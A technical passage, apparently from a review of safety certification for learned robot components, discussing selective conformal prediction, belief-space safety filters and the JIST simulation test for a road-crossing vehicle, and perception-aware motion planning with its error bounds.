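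The accepted images are not a random sample of the images that the 5% guarantee covers, so the miss rate among them can be as high as 5% divided by the share accepted. That is 10% if the vehicle accepts half the images and 50% if it accepts a tenth. If the score selects images with small errors and every interval has the same width, the miss rate among accepted images is instead below 5%.

Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug discovery data set where more than 30% of the prediction sets that looked promising were wrong, despite a nominal miss rate of 1%. In Rubi and Katz's experiments, accepting roughly the narrowest 70% of intervals gave a miss rate of 11.3%, compared with 5.4% for their trained classifier at a similar acceptance rate.

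The 9% figure is the risk per trusted case, meaning the share of trusted cases that are misses. The same 45 misses are 4.5% of all 1,000 cases. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (Bai and Jin, 2026) gives methods for controlling either rate. The rate over all cases suits a fixed limit on total harm, but it can be low simply because the robot seldom trusts its estimator. A claim that trusted estimates are reliable therefore requires the risk per trusted case.

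### Calibrating on the accepted cases

The simplest repair is to fix the score and its threshold first, then calibrate only on the fresh cases that pass. This is Mondrian conformal prediction with acceptance as the group. If 500 of 1,000 fresh cases pass, the bound at alpha = 0.05 is the 476th smallest of their 500 errors, and coverage among accepted cases is at least 95%. The minimum of 19 cases applies to the accepted cases alone, as with any Mondrian group.

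Trying several thresholds on the fresh cases and keeping the best would invalidate the guarantee, just as choosing groups after seeing the errors does. Sometimes the selection rule compares cases, for instance by accepting a new case only if it ranks among the most promising. Jin and Ren then swap each calibration case with the new one and keep that calibration case only if the rule would have made the same selection. The remaining cases are exchangeable with the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues likewise compute the bound only from selected cases.

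### Controlling acceptance and risk together

An engineer may want the robot to accept at least 70% of cases and also to limit the risk among the accepted cases. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Xu, Guo and Wei, 2026) provides two methods for doing this. The risk is the average of a loss between 0 and 1 that never increases when the prediction set grows. If the loss is 1 when the set misses the true value and 0 otherwise, the risk is the ordinary miss rate.

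SCRC-T sets the acceptance threshold from the confidence scores of the calibration cases and the new case together, so that at least 70% of them pass. The threshold does not depend on the order of these cases, so the accepted cases remain exchangeable. If m calibration cases pass, the method chooses the smallest sets whose total loss on those cases is at most (m + 1) × alpha − 1. With m = 499 and alpha = 0.05, this limit is 24 misses. The expected loss among accepted cases is then at most alpha. The calculation must be repeated for every new case.

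Xu and colleagues round (m+1) · alpha up when it is not a whole number, which can allow one miss too many. With m = 500, their rule allows 25 misses, and the expected miss rate can reach 26/501, or 5.2%. Rounding down instead restores the guarantee.

SCRC-I sets both thresholds once and reuses them, which suits a vehicle that processes ten images a second. It requires independent calibration cases and gives a guarantee that holds with probability at least 1 − beta over the choice of those cases. The sets must be large enough that

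(accepted loss) + (loss margin) ≤ alpha · (share accepted − acceptance margin)

where the accepted loss is the total loss on accepted calibration cases divided by the number of all calibration cases. The margins allow for sampling error and shrink in proportion to 1/√n. They can be costly. With 1,000 cases, 70% acceptance, alpha = 0.05 and beta = 0.1, both margins are at least 4.3 percentage points. The right-hand side is then about 3.3%, so no threshold qualifies even if there are no misses at all. If the engineer had fixed the thresholds beforehand, the binomial bound for 700 accepted cases without a miss would be about 0.3% at the same confidence.

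Xu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs in ten classes, and on retinal scans graded by doctors into five levels of disease. On average over 100 repetitions, both methods met their targets for acceptance and risk, and accepted images had much smaller prediction sets than rejected ones. On CIFAR-10, with a 10% risk limit and a 70% acceptance target, SCRC-I had a risk of 9.5% to 9.6% and an average set size of about 2.5 classes. That risk is higher than the formula should allow, because with 10,000 calibration images and beta = 0.1, the margins would hold the loss among accepted calibration images below 8%. The researchers seem to have used smaller margins than the proof requires. The choice of confidence score affected the size of the sets but not whether the methods met their targets.

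Xu and colleagues also describe a search over acceptance thresholds that makes the prediction sets smaller, but their main guarantee does not cover the result of that search. Rejected cases get no prediction set or guarantee and have to go to a fallback.

*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) allows a search over a fixed list of thresholds. The method trains on one part of the data, draws up the list using another and certifies on a third, which it uses only once. With a chosen probability, the certificate gives an upper bound on the risk among accepted cases, a lower bound on the acceptance rate and a bound on the overall benefit after subtracting a penalty for rejections. Its margins adapt to the variance of the loss, which helps when losses are rare. On one image segmentation benchmark, the certified acceptance rates were 22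 percentage points higher than a standard method could certify, but on another there was no gain.

These guarantees each cover a single case, but the lane-keeping vehicle makes 90 decisions while it passes the lorry. If the rejection score and its threshold are fixed, the largest-error score for whole runs still works when it is computed over accepted steps only and set to zero for runs with none. The calibration runs must use the same rejection rule and fallback, because slowing down after a rejection changes every later image.

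## Verifying a safety filter only where inference is trusted

Engineers can also certify a complete safety filter only on accepted cases, where each case is a whole simulated encounter. In Hu's 2026 study of the road crossing, the vehicle decides at the start of an encounter whether to trust its filter. A binomial bound then puts an upper limit on how often trusted encounters end in a collision or with the vehicle off the road. The filter, of a kind that Hu and colleagues introduced in 2023, depends on the vehicle's belief about the person as well as on positions and speeds.

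### The belief-space safety filter

An ordinary safety filter for this crossing guards against every movement that any person could make. It has to allow for a Segway rider at 8 metres per second even when the person has been strolling for several seconds, so the vehicle often stops and waits. A belief-space safety filter narrows the range of movements as it gathers evidence. It also accounts for how its belief about the person could change later in the encounter.

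The filter works on the information state z, which combines the physical state x and the belief b. Hu and colleagues update the belief with a Gaussian likelihood centred on the average velocity of each type of person. A pedestrian can move across the road at −2 to 2 metres per second and a rider at −8 to 0, where the sign gives the direction, so the averages are 0 and −4.

Suppose both Gaussians have a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, and the belief is 70% pedestrian and 30% rider. A movement at −6 metres per second cuts the probability of "pedestrian" to about 4%. A movement at −2 metres per second leaves the belief unchanged because it is equally far from both averages.

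The filter guards against the movements of every type whose probability is at or above the threshold, and these movements form the inferred bound. With a threshold of 0.2, the 70/30 belief gives a bound from −8 to 2 metres per second. When the probability of "pedestrian" falls to 4%, the bound shrinks to −8 to 0. A type that has dropped out returns as soon as its probability rises back to the threshold. If the threshold is zero, no type drops out, and the filter guards against the movements of every type, as an ordinary safety filter does.

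The inference hypothesis then means that the person's actual movement always lies within the inferred bound. A pedestrian whom the vehicle has mistaken for a rider could violate the hypothesis by turning round and walking the other way. The assumption is that the person's earlier movements will have given the vehicle enough evidence to treat this as possible.

### The game against a deceptive opponent

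The filter judges information states by a value function V, which is the solution of a game between the vehicle and the person. Let g(x) be a safety margin that is negative when the vehicle has hit the person or left the road. If the vehicle only has to avoid failure, the value function satisfies

V(z) = min{ g(x), max over u_e of min over u_o of V(z′) }

Here u_e is the vehicle's action, u_o is any movement of the person within the inferred bound at z, and z′ is the next information state. Game theorists call this an Isaacs equation. Hu and colleagues solve a version that adds a term for reaching a destination and also takes the worst case over disturbances and sensor noise.

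V(z) is the smallest margin over the rest of the encounter if the vehicle acts as well as it can and the person acts as harmfully as the bound allows. If V(z) is at least zero, the vehicle can avoid failure for as long as the inference hypothesis holds.

Because z′ includes the updated belief, the person in this game can gain by deception. A movement that leaves the belief uncertain also leaves the inferred bound wide, so the person has more dangerous movements available later. In one simulated encounter, the person alternated between pedestrian-like and rider-like movements for 4.4 seconds to hide their type. The vehicle then turned left, and the person responded with a movement that a rider could not make. This revealed that the person was a pedestrian, who could not move back fast enough to cause a collision, so the vehicle turned right and passed in front. The left turn came from optimizing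 the vehicle's actions in the game, not from a programmed test of the person's type.

The learned safe set contains all information states z whose value V(z) is at least delta, the safe-set level. During driving, the filter predicts the information state that the ordinary controller's action would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, a safety policy learned together with V takes over. Raising delta shrinks the safe set, so the filter intervenes earlier.

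### Two gaps in the proof

The safety proof assumes that the value function is exact and that the person respects the inference hypothesis. For the simplified crossing, which has five state variables, Hu and colleagues could compute the value function accurately on a grid. Under the resulting policy, the vehicle finished in 4.73 seconds on average, compared with 6.27 seconds for a robust policy that always guards against both types. Neither policy failed when the person respected the hypothesis. A policy that considered only the most likely type was slightly faster, at 4.49 seconds, but failed in 11% of trials.

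The full crossing has 18 variables, far more than the seven or so that Hu considers practical for a grid. So Hu and colleagues trained neural networks by reinforcement learning, with simulated vehicles and people improving by playing against each other. The simulator replaced any movement outside the inferred bound with one inside it. The result only approximates V, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that it has no theoretical guarantee. They ran 1,000 trials against a person trained to exploit the vehicle's belief. The table gives the shares that failed or ran out of time after 10 seconds.

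| Vehicle's policy | Person stays within the bound: failed / timed out | Person may leave the bound: failed / timed out |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely type only | 40.7% / 0% | 62.5% / 0% |
| Drops unlikely types permanently | 31.2% / 8.3% | 51.3% / 2.3% |
| Robust, without learning | 22.3% / 62.3% | 8.1% / 76.3% |
| Belief-space | 5.7% / 0.2% | 36.4% / 0% |

The belief-space policy failed in 5.7% of trials even though the inference hypothesis held in all of them. These failures must come from errors in the networks or from starting states from which no policy could have avoided failure. When the person was free to leave the bound, the failure rate rose to 36.4%, more than four times that of the robust policy. But the robust policy was not very practical, because it seldom got past the person in time.

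A broken hypothesis doesn't always cause a collision. In another simulated encounter, the vehicle started with a 92% belief that the person would not cross and assigned 1% to every other destination, below that example's threshold of 5%. The person did cross, and later turned back abruptly towards a destination that the vehicle had dropped. The vehicle quickly updated its belief, the dropped destinations returned to the bound, and the vehicle passed safely. From the same start, the policy that permanently drops unlikely destinations led to a collision.

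### Certifying a learned safe set by simulation

Simulated encounters can address both gaps at once, because a failure counts whether the network or the inference caused it. The direct method in Hu's study comes from Lin and Bansal, who developed it for learned value functions of the physical state alone. Their earlier method, in *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022), searched for the highest learned value at which the policy still failed and raised the safe-set level above it. A single starting state with a greatly overestimated value could therefore eliminate much of the safe set.

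The newer method tolerates some failures:

1. Fix a safe-set level and draw N independent starts from the learned safe set. The simplest way is to draw starts from the whole state space and discard those below the level.
2. Simulate each start under the learned policy and record the smallest safety margin.
3. Count the k runs whose smallest margin shows a failure.
4. Use the binomial bound described earlier to find epsilon, the certified failure rate, for the chosen beta.

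Lin and Bansal tested this on three simulated cars that had to avoid one another. Accepting a few failures lowered the certified safety from 99.999% to 99.974% but increased the volume of the safe set by about 45%.

They also derived the bound from split conformal prediction, using the negated smallest margin as the nonconformity score and setting alpha = (k+1)/(N+1). The probability that a new run is safe then has a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. In one test, 731 of 3,684,118 runs failed, which gave 90% confidence that at least 99.979% of starts were safe.

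If the value function is poor, the method may certify nothing. For a simulated rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, no safe set met a failure rate of 0.01%. Lin and Bansal obtained a sizeable safe set by retraining the value function on the simulated outcomes. Hu instead leaves the value function unchanged and removes starting states where the vehicle's inference is likely to fail.

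Hu first applied the direct method to the full crossing without this restriction. Each starting state now included a belief as well as positions and speeds, and a fixed adversarial policy controlled the person for 10 seconds. With a safe-set level of 0.1, 438 of 20,000 runs (2.19%) failed. At beta = 0.00001, this certifies a failure rate of at most 2.66%, or safety of at least 97.34%. Raising the safe-set level to 0.7 increased the certified safety to 98.7%.

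The person's movement left the inferred bound in only 475 of the 20,000 runs, but 338 of those (71%) were unsafe. Of the other 19,525 runs, 100 (0.5%) were unsafe. Runs where inference failed were therefore about 140 times as likely to be unsafe, and they accounted for 77% of all unsafe runs.

### The Joint Inference-Safety Test

Hu's Joint Inference-Safety Test (JIST) makes use of this difference. It adds an inference score h(z), which is zero or higher where the designer expects inference to be reliable and negative elsewhere. The trusted region is the part of the learned safe set with a non-negative score:

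trusted region = all z with V(z) ≥ delta and h(z) ≥ 0

The test repeats the four steps above but draws its N starts from the trusted region. Epsilon is the binomial bound for k failures in N runs. With probability at least 1 − beta, a new start drawn the same way from the trusted region leads to failure with probability at most epsilon.

This applies the direct method's theorem to a smaller set. The N runs are still independent and come from one distribution, which is all the binomial bound requires. The same reasoning works for any set of starts the engineer fixes before the test.

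The proof never uses the accuracy of h. If the score rejected half of all starts by the toss of a coin, the certificate would be equally valid, but the failure rate would stay the same. If the direct method's failure rate is p, and the score rejects a share r of starts that would have failed at a rate q, the failure rate among accepted starts is

(p − r · q) / (1 − r)

This is lower than p only if q is higher than p, so the score has to pick out starts that fail more often than average. Hu expects JIST to do better than the direct method when wrong inference is rare but causes most failures. If errors in the value function caused most failures, rejecting starts with doubtful inference would mainly add unnecessary rejections.

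The vehicle computes V and h at the start of an encounter. If the start is in the trusted region, the filter runs as usual for the 10 seconds that the test covered. Otherwise, the vehicle hands control to a human driver or uses a more cautious filter, so the certified failure rate does not include the risk from these encounters.

Hu trained a classifier to provide the inference score. It predicts from the initial information state alone whether the person will stay within the inferred bound at every step. To label the training data, Hu simulated a million randomly drawn starts and recorded whether the person did so. On 200,000 test starts, the classifier rejected 4.67% and misclassified 0.92%. Hu suggests that a vehicle with a neural trajectory predictor could use the predictor's confidence as the score instead.

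### Results on the road crossing

Hu ran both tests with 20,000 simulated encounters, a safe-set level of 0.1 and beta = 0.00001.

| | Direct method | JIST |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 438 | 107 |
| Observed failure rate | 2.19% | 0.54% |
| Certified failure rate | 2.66% | 0.79% |
| Certified safety | 97.34% | 99.21% |
| Failures with wrong inference | 338 | 101 |

JIST reduced the certified failure rate by a factor of more than three. Its certified safety was also 1 to 2 percentage points higher than the direct method's at other low and moderate safe-set levels.

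Both tests used the same number of certification runs, but training the classifier took another million. Adding those runs to the direct method would not have let it match the classifier's guarantee. At the same observed failure rate, 1,020,000 runs would have certified about 97.75%, because extra runs only bring the bound closer to the true failure rate of around 2.2%. Raising the guarantee further requires a better filter or a smaller set of starts.

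Raising the safe-set level also makes the set smaller, so the direct method can match JIST's certified safety by rejecting more starts. Hu compared the two methods over 20,000 random encounters. For each JIST certificate, Hu found the higher level at which the direct method certified the same safety, then counted the starts each method rejected. JIST's rejection rate could be as low as the classifier's, while the direct method rejected far more. At a level of 0.7, the direct method certified only 98.7%, so matching 99.21% would require a higher level.

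The classifier's 4.67% rejection rate probably overstates the share of starts it rejects within the safe set. Because it misclassified 0.92% of the test starts, inference must have failed for between 3.75% and 5.59% of them. Inference failed in only 2.4% of the direct method's runs, which all began in the learned safe set. The classifier's test starts were apparently more difficult, perhaps because some came from outside that set.

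Wrong inference was still involved in 101 of JIST's 107 failures, or 94%. If accepted runs with wrong inference failed as often as in the direct test, the classifier accepted about 140 such runs. A better classifier could therefore improve the certificate considerably. With only the other six failures, the certificate would have been about 99.88%.

Better inference alone does not easily explain the mix of failures. A perfect classifier would have removed all 475 runs with failed inference from the direct test, leaving 100 failures in 19,525 runs, or 0.51%. JIST's rate of 0.54% is almost the same, but only six of its failures occurred with correct inference, compared with 100 in the direct test. The classifier seems to have missed about 30% of the failures with wrong inference while removing over 90% of those with correct inference, which it was not trained to detect.

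JIST may have learned to reject dangerous starts in general. If the person is already close, the vehicle has little time to gather evidence and little room to swerve, so poor inference and collisions could be common in the same places. In that case, a classifier trained directly on collisions might work as well or better. Comparing the two at the same rejection rate would show how much of JIST's advantage comes from its focus on inference.

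### Random starts and real encounters

The certified failure rate of 0.79% is an average over the starts that the simulator draws. Hu and colleagues randomized both the initial belief and the positions in their 2023 trials, which gives a broad test. But a real vehicle may begin most encounters with nearly the same belief, and people may step out mainly at a few kinds of places. If no group of trusted starts is more than ten times as common in traffic as in the simulator, the failure rate in traffic could be up to ten times the certified rate, or 7.9%, even if everyone behaved like the simulated person.

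Failures may also be concentrated in one small part of the trusted region. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, studied a related problem, in which an engineer estimates a reachable set from simulated end points. A bound on the probability outside the estimate allows the estimate to miss a thin or distant part of the set completely. To locate the whole set to within a distance r, the number of samples has to grow in proportion to

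(e^(LT) / r)^n

where n is the number of state variables, T is the length of the run, and L limits how fast neighbouring states can move apart. They proved that no estimator based on independent samples can avoid this growth in the worst case. With 18 variables, 95% confidence and an accuracy of one tenth of the initial set's radius, their lower bound exceeds four trillion samples, even without the growth over time.

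Twenty thousand runs are enough for the binomial bound in any number of dimensions because the bound doesn't have to locate the failures. But those runs don't show whether the remaining 0.5% of failures are scattered or all come from one recognizable situation.

### Repeating the check during a long encounter

JIST checks whether the information state is in the trusted region only at the start, and its guarantee covers the next 10 seconds. The guarantee still holds if the information state leaves the region during that time, because the simulated runs include such cases. For longer encounters, Hu suggests the vehicle could repeat the check as it drives. This needs an additional argument, because the information state at a later check does not come from the distribution that the test used.

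Suppose 1% of the trusted region consists of states where the person is close and the belief is undecided, and half the runs that start there fail. These failures add only 0.5 percentage points to the failure rate in the test. But a deceptive person tries to bring about these states. If encounters reach one of them after 10 seconds, the next check accepts the state, and about half of those encounters fail in the following 10 seconds.

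Beliefs can also change abruptly. Hu and colleagues tested their filter with a neural network that predicts another car's path. The vehicle's belief consisted of 64 possible trajectories and their probabilities, and small deviations in the other car's movement could quickly cause large changes in it. An encounter that looked safe might therefore fail a check moments later, when the driver or fallback has little time to respond.

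Even if every later state had the right distribution, the risks would add up. Ten periods of 10 seconds, each with a certified failure rate of 0.79%, give a union bound of 7.9%. An engineer can get a more direct guarantee by simulating the whole encounter, including every check and any handover to a fallback, and counting failures. The binomial bound then applies without further assumptions about the later states, but only up to the simulated duration.

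A finite set of simulated runs cannot by itself show that a system will stay safe forever. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, study systems whose random disturbances are independent from step to step and can take any value in a known, bounded range. They show that such a system can stay safe forever with positive probability only if its safe states include a robust invariant set, which no possible disturbance can make it leave. They compute such a set from the known equations of motion, then use samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely within a fixed time.

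For the road crossing, a suitable set might contain states where the vehicle has passed the person and is driving away. The certificate would then only have to cover the time until the vehicle reaches that set. But the method of Wu and colleagues does not apply directly, because a person who responds to the vehicle is not an independent disturbance.

### Choosing the safe-set level

The binomial bound assumes that the engineer fixes the filter, the inference score and the safe-set level before the test. Hu's procedure allows the engineer to repeat the test with a larger epsilon, delta or N if the first attempt does not reach the desired confidence. Each repetition is another chance to draw an unusually favourable sample, so the probability of a wrong certificate can exceed beta. In *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025), Lin and Bansal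 also use simulated failures to find the level at which a learned safe set meets a required failure rate.

*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats this kind of choice as testing several hypotheses at once. The simplest correction is to divide beta by the number of levels the engineer might choose. With ten levels, each test uses beta = 0.000001. For 107 failures in 20,000 runs, this lowers the certified safety only from 99.21% to about 99.18%. The drop is small because beta is already very small.

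Their second method, fixed sequence testing, uses the full beta for every level instead of dividing it. The engineer sets a target, such as a failure rate of 1%, and an order for testing the levels, for instance from the strictest to the most permissive. With 20,000 runs per level, a level passes if it has at most about 140 failures. The engineer stops at the first level that does not pass and may use any of the earlier ones. The guarantee holds for any order chosen before the test, but a poor order may end the search too early.

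A stricter level is not always safer. Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2025), in *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters*, found this in a simulated overtaking task with ten state variables. They trained five filters and used conformal prediction to correct each one for overestimating safety. The filter with the largest correction switched to its safety policy earliest relative to its own value function, but failed in 22% of 50 trials. The filter with the smallest correction failed in 2%, and the vehicle failed in 46% without any filter. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that early switching puts the safety policy in states that were rare in its training.

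The calibration runs for these corrections came from filters with a different switching threshold, so they were not exchangeable with runs of the corrected filters. Tabbara and colleagues therefore recommend a second stage, in which the engineer freezes the finished filter and certifies it on new runs with the same bound that Lin and Bansal use. This bound is loose when there are few runs. For example, a combination of the five filters failed in two of 50 trials, which certifies a failure rate of at most about 12% at 95% confidence.

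An alternative is to adjust the switching threshold while the robot operates. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) uses an adaptive conformal method to estimate the range of possible safety values for the ordinary controller's action. If the range includes unsafe values, the learned safety policy takes over. In two simulated environments, this led to fewer violations than a fixed threshold, especially under unfamiliar conditions. Huriot and colleagues describe the guarantee as soft, so it cannot replace a certified failure rate for each encounter.

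### Evidence from a single scenario

All of JIST's published numbers come from one simulated crossing with one vehicle and one person. The vehicle knew both positions exactly and had to infer only the person's type and destination, so the experiment included no errors from a camera or a learned position estimator. A learned classifier predicted when a Bayesian update with known likelihoods would fail. Hu names filters with neural trajectory predictors as the next step. These filters' failures may be harder to predict from the starting state, and if the classifier misses more of them, JIST will certify less at the same rejection rate.

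## Planning and control that keep the robot in the trusted region

A robot that starts where its estimator is reliable can still drive to a place where the estimator is unreliable, so checking only the starting position is not enough. Suppose the lane-keeping vehicle's training images all come from within 1 metre of the lane centre. If the vehicle moves 1.5 metres from the centre to pass a cyclist, its images will be unlike any the network was trained on. The network's estimate may then be a metre off, and the controller will still use it to steer.

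Reachability analysis can show that a given manoeuvre stays inside the trusted region, but a planner still has to find one that does. It can do this by treating the edge of the region as an obstacle. It has to keep some distance from that edge, because the vehicle never follows its plan exactly and its position estimate is never exact.

### Where perception, observer and controller all work

*Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2022) presents a planner designed to keep robots that steer by camera in the trusted region. A network estimates the part of the state that a single image shows, such as position and heading. An observer, which does the same job as a Kalman filter, combines these estimates with a motion model to track the whole state, including speed. A controller uses the observer's output to follow the planned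 path.

The trusted region, which Chou and colleagues call the trusted domain, is the overlap of three sets of states:

- those whose visible part lies within the range of the training images
- those where the controller can bring the robot back to its plan
- those where the observer's estimate converges to the true state.

The last two conditions rest on contraction theory. A controller contracts at rate lambda if, without disturbances, the distance between the robot and its plan shrinks in proportion to e^(−lambda·t) or faster. The rate for a simulated car is 2.5 per second, so a deviation shrinks to about 8% of its size in one second. An optimization program finds weights for measuring distance under which the controller contracts.

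The overlap can be quite restrictive. For the car, it contained only headings within 60 degrees of straight ahead and speeds from 2 to 5. The car could not turn round or stop without leaving it, so a fallback that brakes to a stop would take the car out of the region where the analysis holds. The planner also has to know where the obstacles are, and their positions must lie within the range covered in training.

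### Three bounds on the perception error

The planner needs an error bound for every state the robot might reach, including states between the training images. Chou and colleagues offer three.

The global bound is a single number at least as large as the biggest error anywhere in the region. It works well if the network is about equally accurate everywhere, but one place with a large error makes the bound too large everywhere else.

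The Lipschitz bound uses a constant L that limits how much the error can change per unit of distance. If the error at a training state is 5 cm and L is 0.1, the error half a metre away is at most 10 cm. The planner picks the training state that gives the lowest bound at the planned position, then allows for the robot straying from the plan:

error ≤ min over training states i of (error_i + L · distance from plan to i) + L · (largest deviation from plan)

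This bound is tight when the robot keeps close to its plan, but it grows with every extra centimetre of possible deviation.

The buffered bound avoids that growth. It takes the worst training error among the states the robot could reach and adds L · R, where R is the radius of the largest ball without training data in the region. For the car, L was 0.024 and R was 0.69, so the buffer was about 0.017. Sparse data make R large and the bound loose.

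Both local bounds use errors on training images, which conformal prediction does not allow. They can do so because each error is measured at a particular state, and L limits how much the error can change between that state and its neighbours. This only works if L is finite. If the training images were noisy, two images of the same state could give different errors, and no finite L would exist. Chou and colleagues therefore train on noiseless simulated images and add a known limit on sensor noise separately.

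### Constants estimated from extremes

L is not known in advance, and the steepest slope found in a sample is only a lower limit on it, because a steeper one may lie between the sampled states. Chou and colleagues estimate L using extreme value theory, which describes how the largest values in samples are distributed. The usual procedure draws many batches, records the largest slope in each, and fits a distribution with a finite upper end to these maxima. The estimate of L is the upper end of the fitted distribution plus a margin.

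The margin is meant to make the estimate large enough with a chosen probability, say 95%, but this probability is correct only in the limit of infinite samples. With any actual data set, the true probability is unknown, and a narrow fault may not show up at all. If a reflection makes the state estimate jump within one centimetre of travel, a validation set can easily contain no images from that centimetre. If the guarantee depends on three constants, each estimated independently at 95%, the probability that all three estimates are large enough is 0.95³, or about 86%.

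A split conformal bound is exact for any sample size but can fail when a planner changes the route, whereas a worst-case bound over a region holds for every route inside it if its constants are right.

### How tracking and estimation errors feed each other

Let d_c be the distance between the robot and its plan and d_e the distance between the estimate and the true state. Their rates of change satisfy two coupled inequalities:

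rate of d_c ≤ −lambda_c · d_c + K · d_e + a_c

rate of d_e ≤ −lambda_e · d_e + J · d_c + a_e

The contraction rates lambda_c and lambda_e set how fast the errors shrink. The term a_c covers disturbances to the motion, and a_e covers disturbances, sensor noise and the perception error bound. K measures how strongly a wrong estimate pushes the robot off its plan. Chou and colleagues keep K small by comparing the command given with the nearest command that would still bring the robot back at the required rate, so a wrong estimate that still produces a good command does not increase K.

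J is zero for the global and buffered bounds, so the estimation error d_e levels off at a_e/lambda_e at most, and the tracking bound d_c at (a_c + K · d_e)/lambda_c. For the car, K was 3.28 and lambda_c was 2.5, so each unit of lasting estimation error added about 1.3 units to the tracking bound.

With the Lipschitz bound, J is positive, which creates a feedback loop. When the robot strays from the plan, the perception error bound rises. A larger perception error worsens the estimate, which makes the robot stray further. The bounds level off only if K · J is less than lambda_c · lambda_e. Otherwise they keep growing, and the planner can accept only short motions.

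### A planner that rejects untrusted motions

The planner grows a tree of possible motions from the starting state:

1. Pick a point already in the tree and apply a random command for a random time.
2. Solve the two inequalities along this motion. The result is a tube around the planned path that contains every state the robot could be in.
3. Reject the motion if the tube touches an obstacle or leaves the trusted region. Reject it also if the estimate could leave the area where the controller and observer work, or if either error exceeds the limit up to which K was estimated.
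4. Stop when the whole tube lies inside the goal.

The estimate has to stay inside as well as the true state, because the controller computes its commands from the estimate.

Chou and colleagues compared this planner with a version without the region checks and with a planner that assumed perfect state estimates. They simulated 150 plans for the car and 150 for a drone that flies in a vertical plane. The table gives the average ratio of final to initial tracking error and the number of runs in which the robot left its computed tube.

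| | Region enforced | Region ignored | Perfect estimates assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car: final/initial tracking error | 0.175 | 17.49 | 1.52 |
| Car: runs outside tube | 0 | 90 | 60 |
| Drone: final/initial tracking error | 0.151 | 39.30 | 40.56 |
| Drone: runs outside tube | 0 | 61 | 142 |

The averages are large mainly because of a few disastrous runs. For the car with the region ignored, the standard deviation was 79.86, more than four times the mean, yet 60 of the 150 runs stayed inside their tubes. The counts are therefore a better measure of how often runs failed. In one crash, the plan left the range of the training images, the network's error rose, the observer's estimate drifted away, and the car followed it. With the region enforced, none of the 150 runs failed, so the failure rate is at most about 2%, at 95% confidence.

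A third experiment showed that staying in the region can also improve the estimate. A robot arm held a rubber duck at an unknown angle and had to determine the duck's orientation to within 0.1 radians on each axis, using a fixed camera. The planner achieved this in all 100 trials. Without the region checks, it succeeded in 79, and in one failure the arm moved so close to the camera that the duck left the frame. When the arm stayed still, it succeeded in 7.

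All of this took place in simulation, and planning took from 45 seconds for the arm to six minutes for the drone.

### Paying for poor perception instead of forbidding it

Perception often gets worse gradually, so a sharp boundary either excludes usable places or admits places where perception is poor. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) uses an error bound that varies with the state and leaves the trade-off to an optimizer.

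A pretrained vision network turns each image into a long list of features, and a smaller network compresses these into a few numbers (three for a simulated car). The smaller network is trained so that these numbers match a linear function of the state. The planner can then treat the camera as a linear sensor with a bounded error. The bound is a polynomial in the state, fitted to lie above the errors measured on calibration images. The fitting program allows errors above the polynomial with a penalty, so the bound has no stated coverage. Conformal bounds computed separately for each region could replace it.

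The optimizer chooses the path and the feedback rule together. Every state in the resulting tube must satisfy the safety constraints for all errors within the bound, and the objective penalizes larger tubes. The robot may cross an area with poor perception if there is room for a wider tube, but the penalty favors routes with a good view. In a simulated parking lot with a nearly opaque patch in front of the overhead camera, the optimized path went around the patch, while a planner that assumed perfect observations drove through it.

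The car violated a constraint in 1.6% of 750 simulated runs in the parking lot. The rate was 6.5% for the planner that assumed perfect observations and 55.9% for one that sought information but left no safety margins. If the proof's assumptions had held in every run, the 1.6% rate would have been zero.

One likely reason is that the error bound does not always hold. Leeman and colleagues tested it at 500 random states, and it held at 91.4% of them after calibration on 50 images and at 99% after calibration on 500 or 1,500. The proof requires the bound to hold at all 30 steps of the car's plan. If misses were independent, a 99% rate would leave about 74% of runs without a miss, and a 91.4% rate would leave about 7%. Most misses evidently do no harm, because the tube allows for the worst possible error at all steps at once. The other gap is that the proof accounts for the error made by approximating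 the car's motion as linear, but the software does not.

Leeman and colleagues note that the bound is most reliable near the calibration data. Because the bound is a polynomial, it has a value even where there are no data, and a low value there may be meaningless. An engineer would have to add the calibrated area to the planner's constraints, which reintroduces a boundary like the one Chou and colleagues use.

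VISION-SLS was safe in all runs of the simulated racing task that Yang and colleagues used for their grid-based conformal bound, compared with the 93% they reported. It also steered a small wheeled robot through an office using the robot's onboard camera. All three office runs stayed inside their tubes, which is encouraging, but three runs are too few to bound a failure rate usefully.

### Filtering actions by how uncertain the estimate is

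A safety filter has to judge whatever action the ordinary controller proposes, at any moment and with whatever uncertainty the estimator has by then, whereas a planner works out its route in advance. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (Paudel and Borquez, 2026) extends the usual filter to work on the estimate and its covariance, together with any part of the state the robot knows exactly. Like the belief-space filter for the road crossing, the extended filter solves a game over information states, but here the uncertainty is about the robot's own position or that of another vehicle.

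The opponent in this game can choose any innovation within kappa standard deviations. The innovation is the difference between a new measurement and the one the estimator predicted. It moves the estimate, so a series of unlucky measurements can push the estimate towards danger. The filter also enlarges every obstacle by kappa times the largest standard deviation of the position estimate. When that estimate is uncertain, the robot therefore has to keep further away from obstacles, but it can still move freely in open space.

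If the value function is positive at some moment, the true position is outside the failure set at that moment with a probability of at least

1 − e^(−kappa²/2)

for two position coordinates. This is 98.9% for kappa = 3 and 86.5% for kappa = 2. It requires the estimation error to be Gaussian with exactly the covariance that the estimator reports, or a smaller one. That is a lot to ask of a learned estimator, and Paudel and Borquez tested only Kalman-type filters. Even a Kalman filter can report far too small a covariance when its motion model is wrong, as Weisman and colleagues found.

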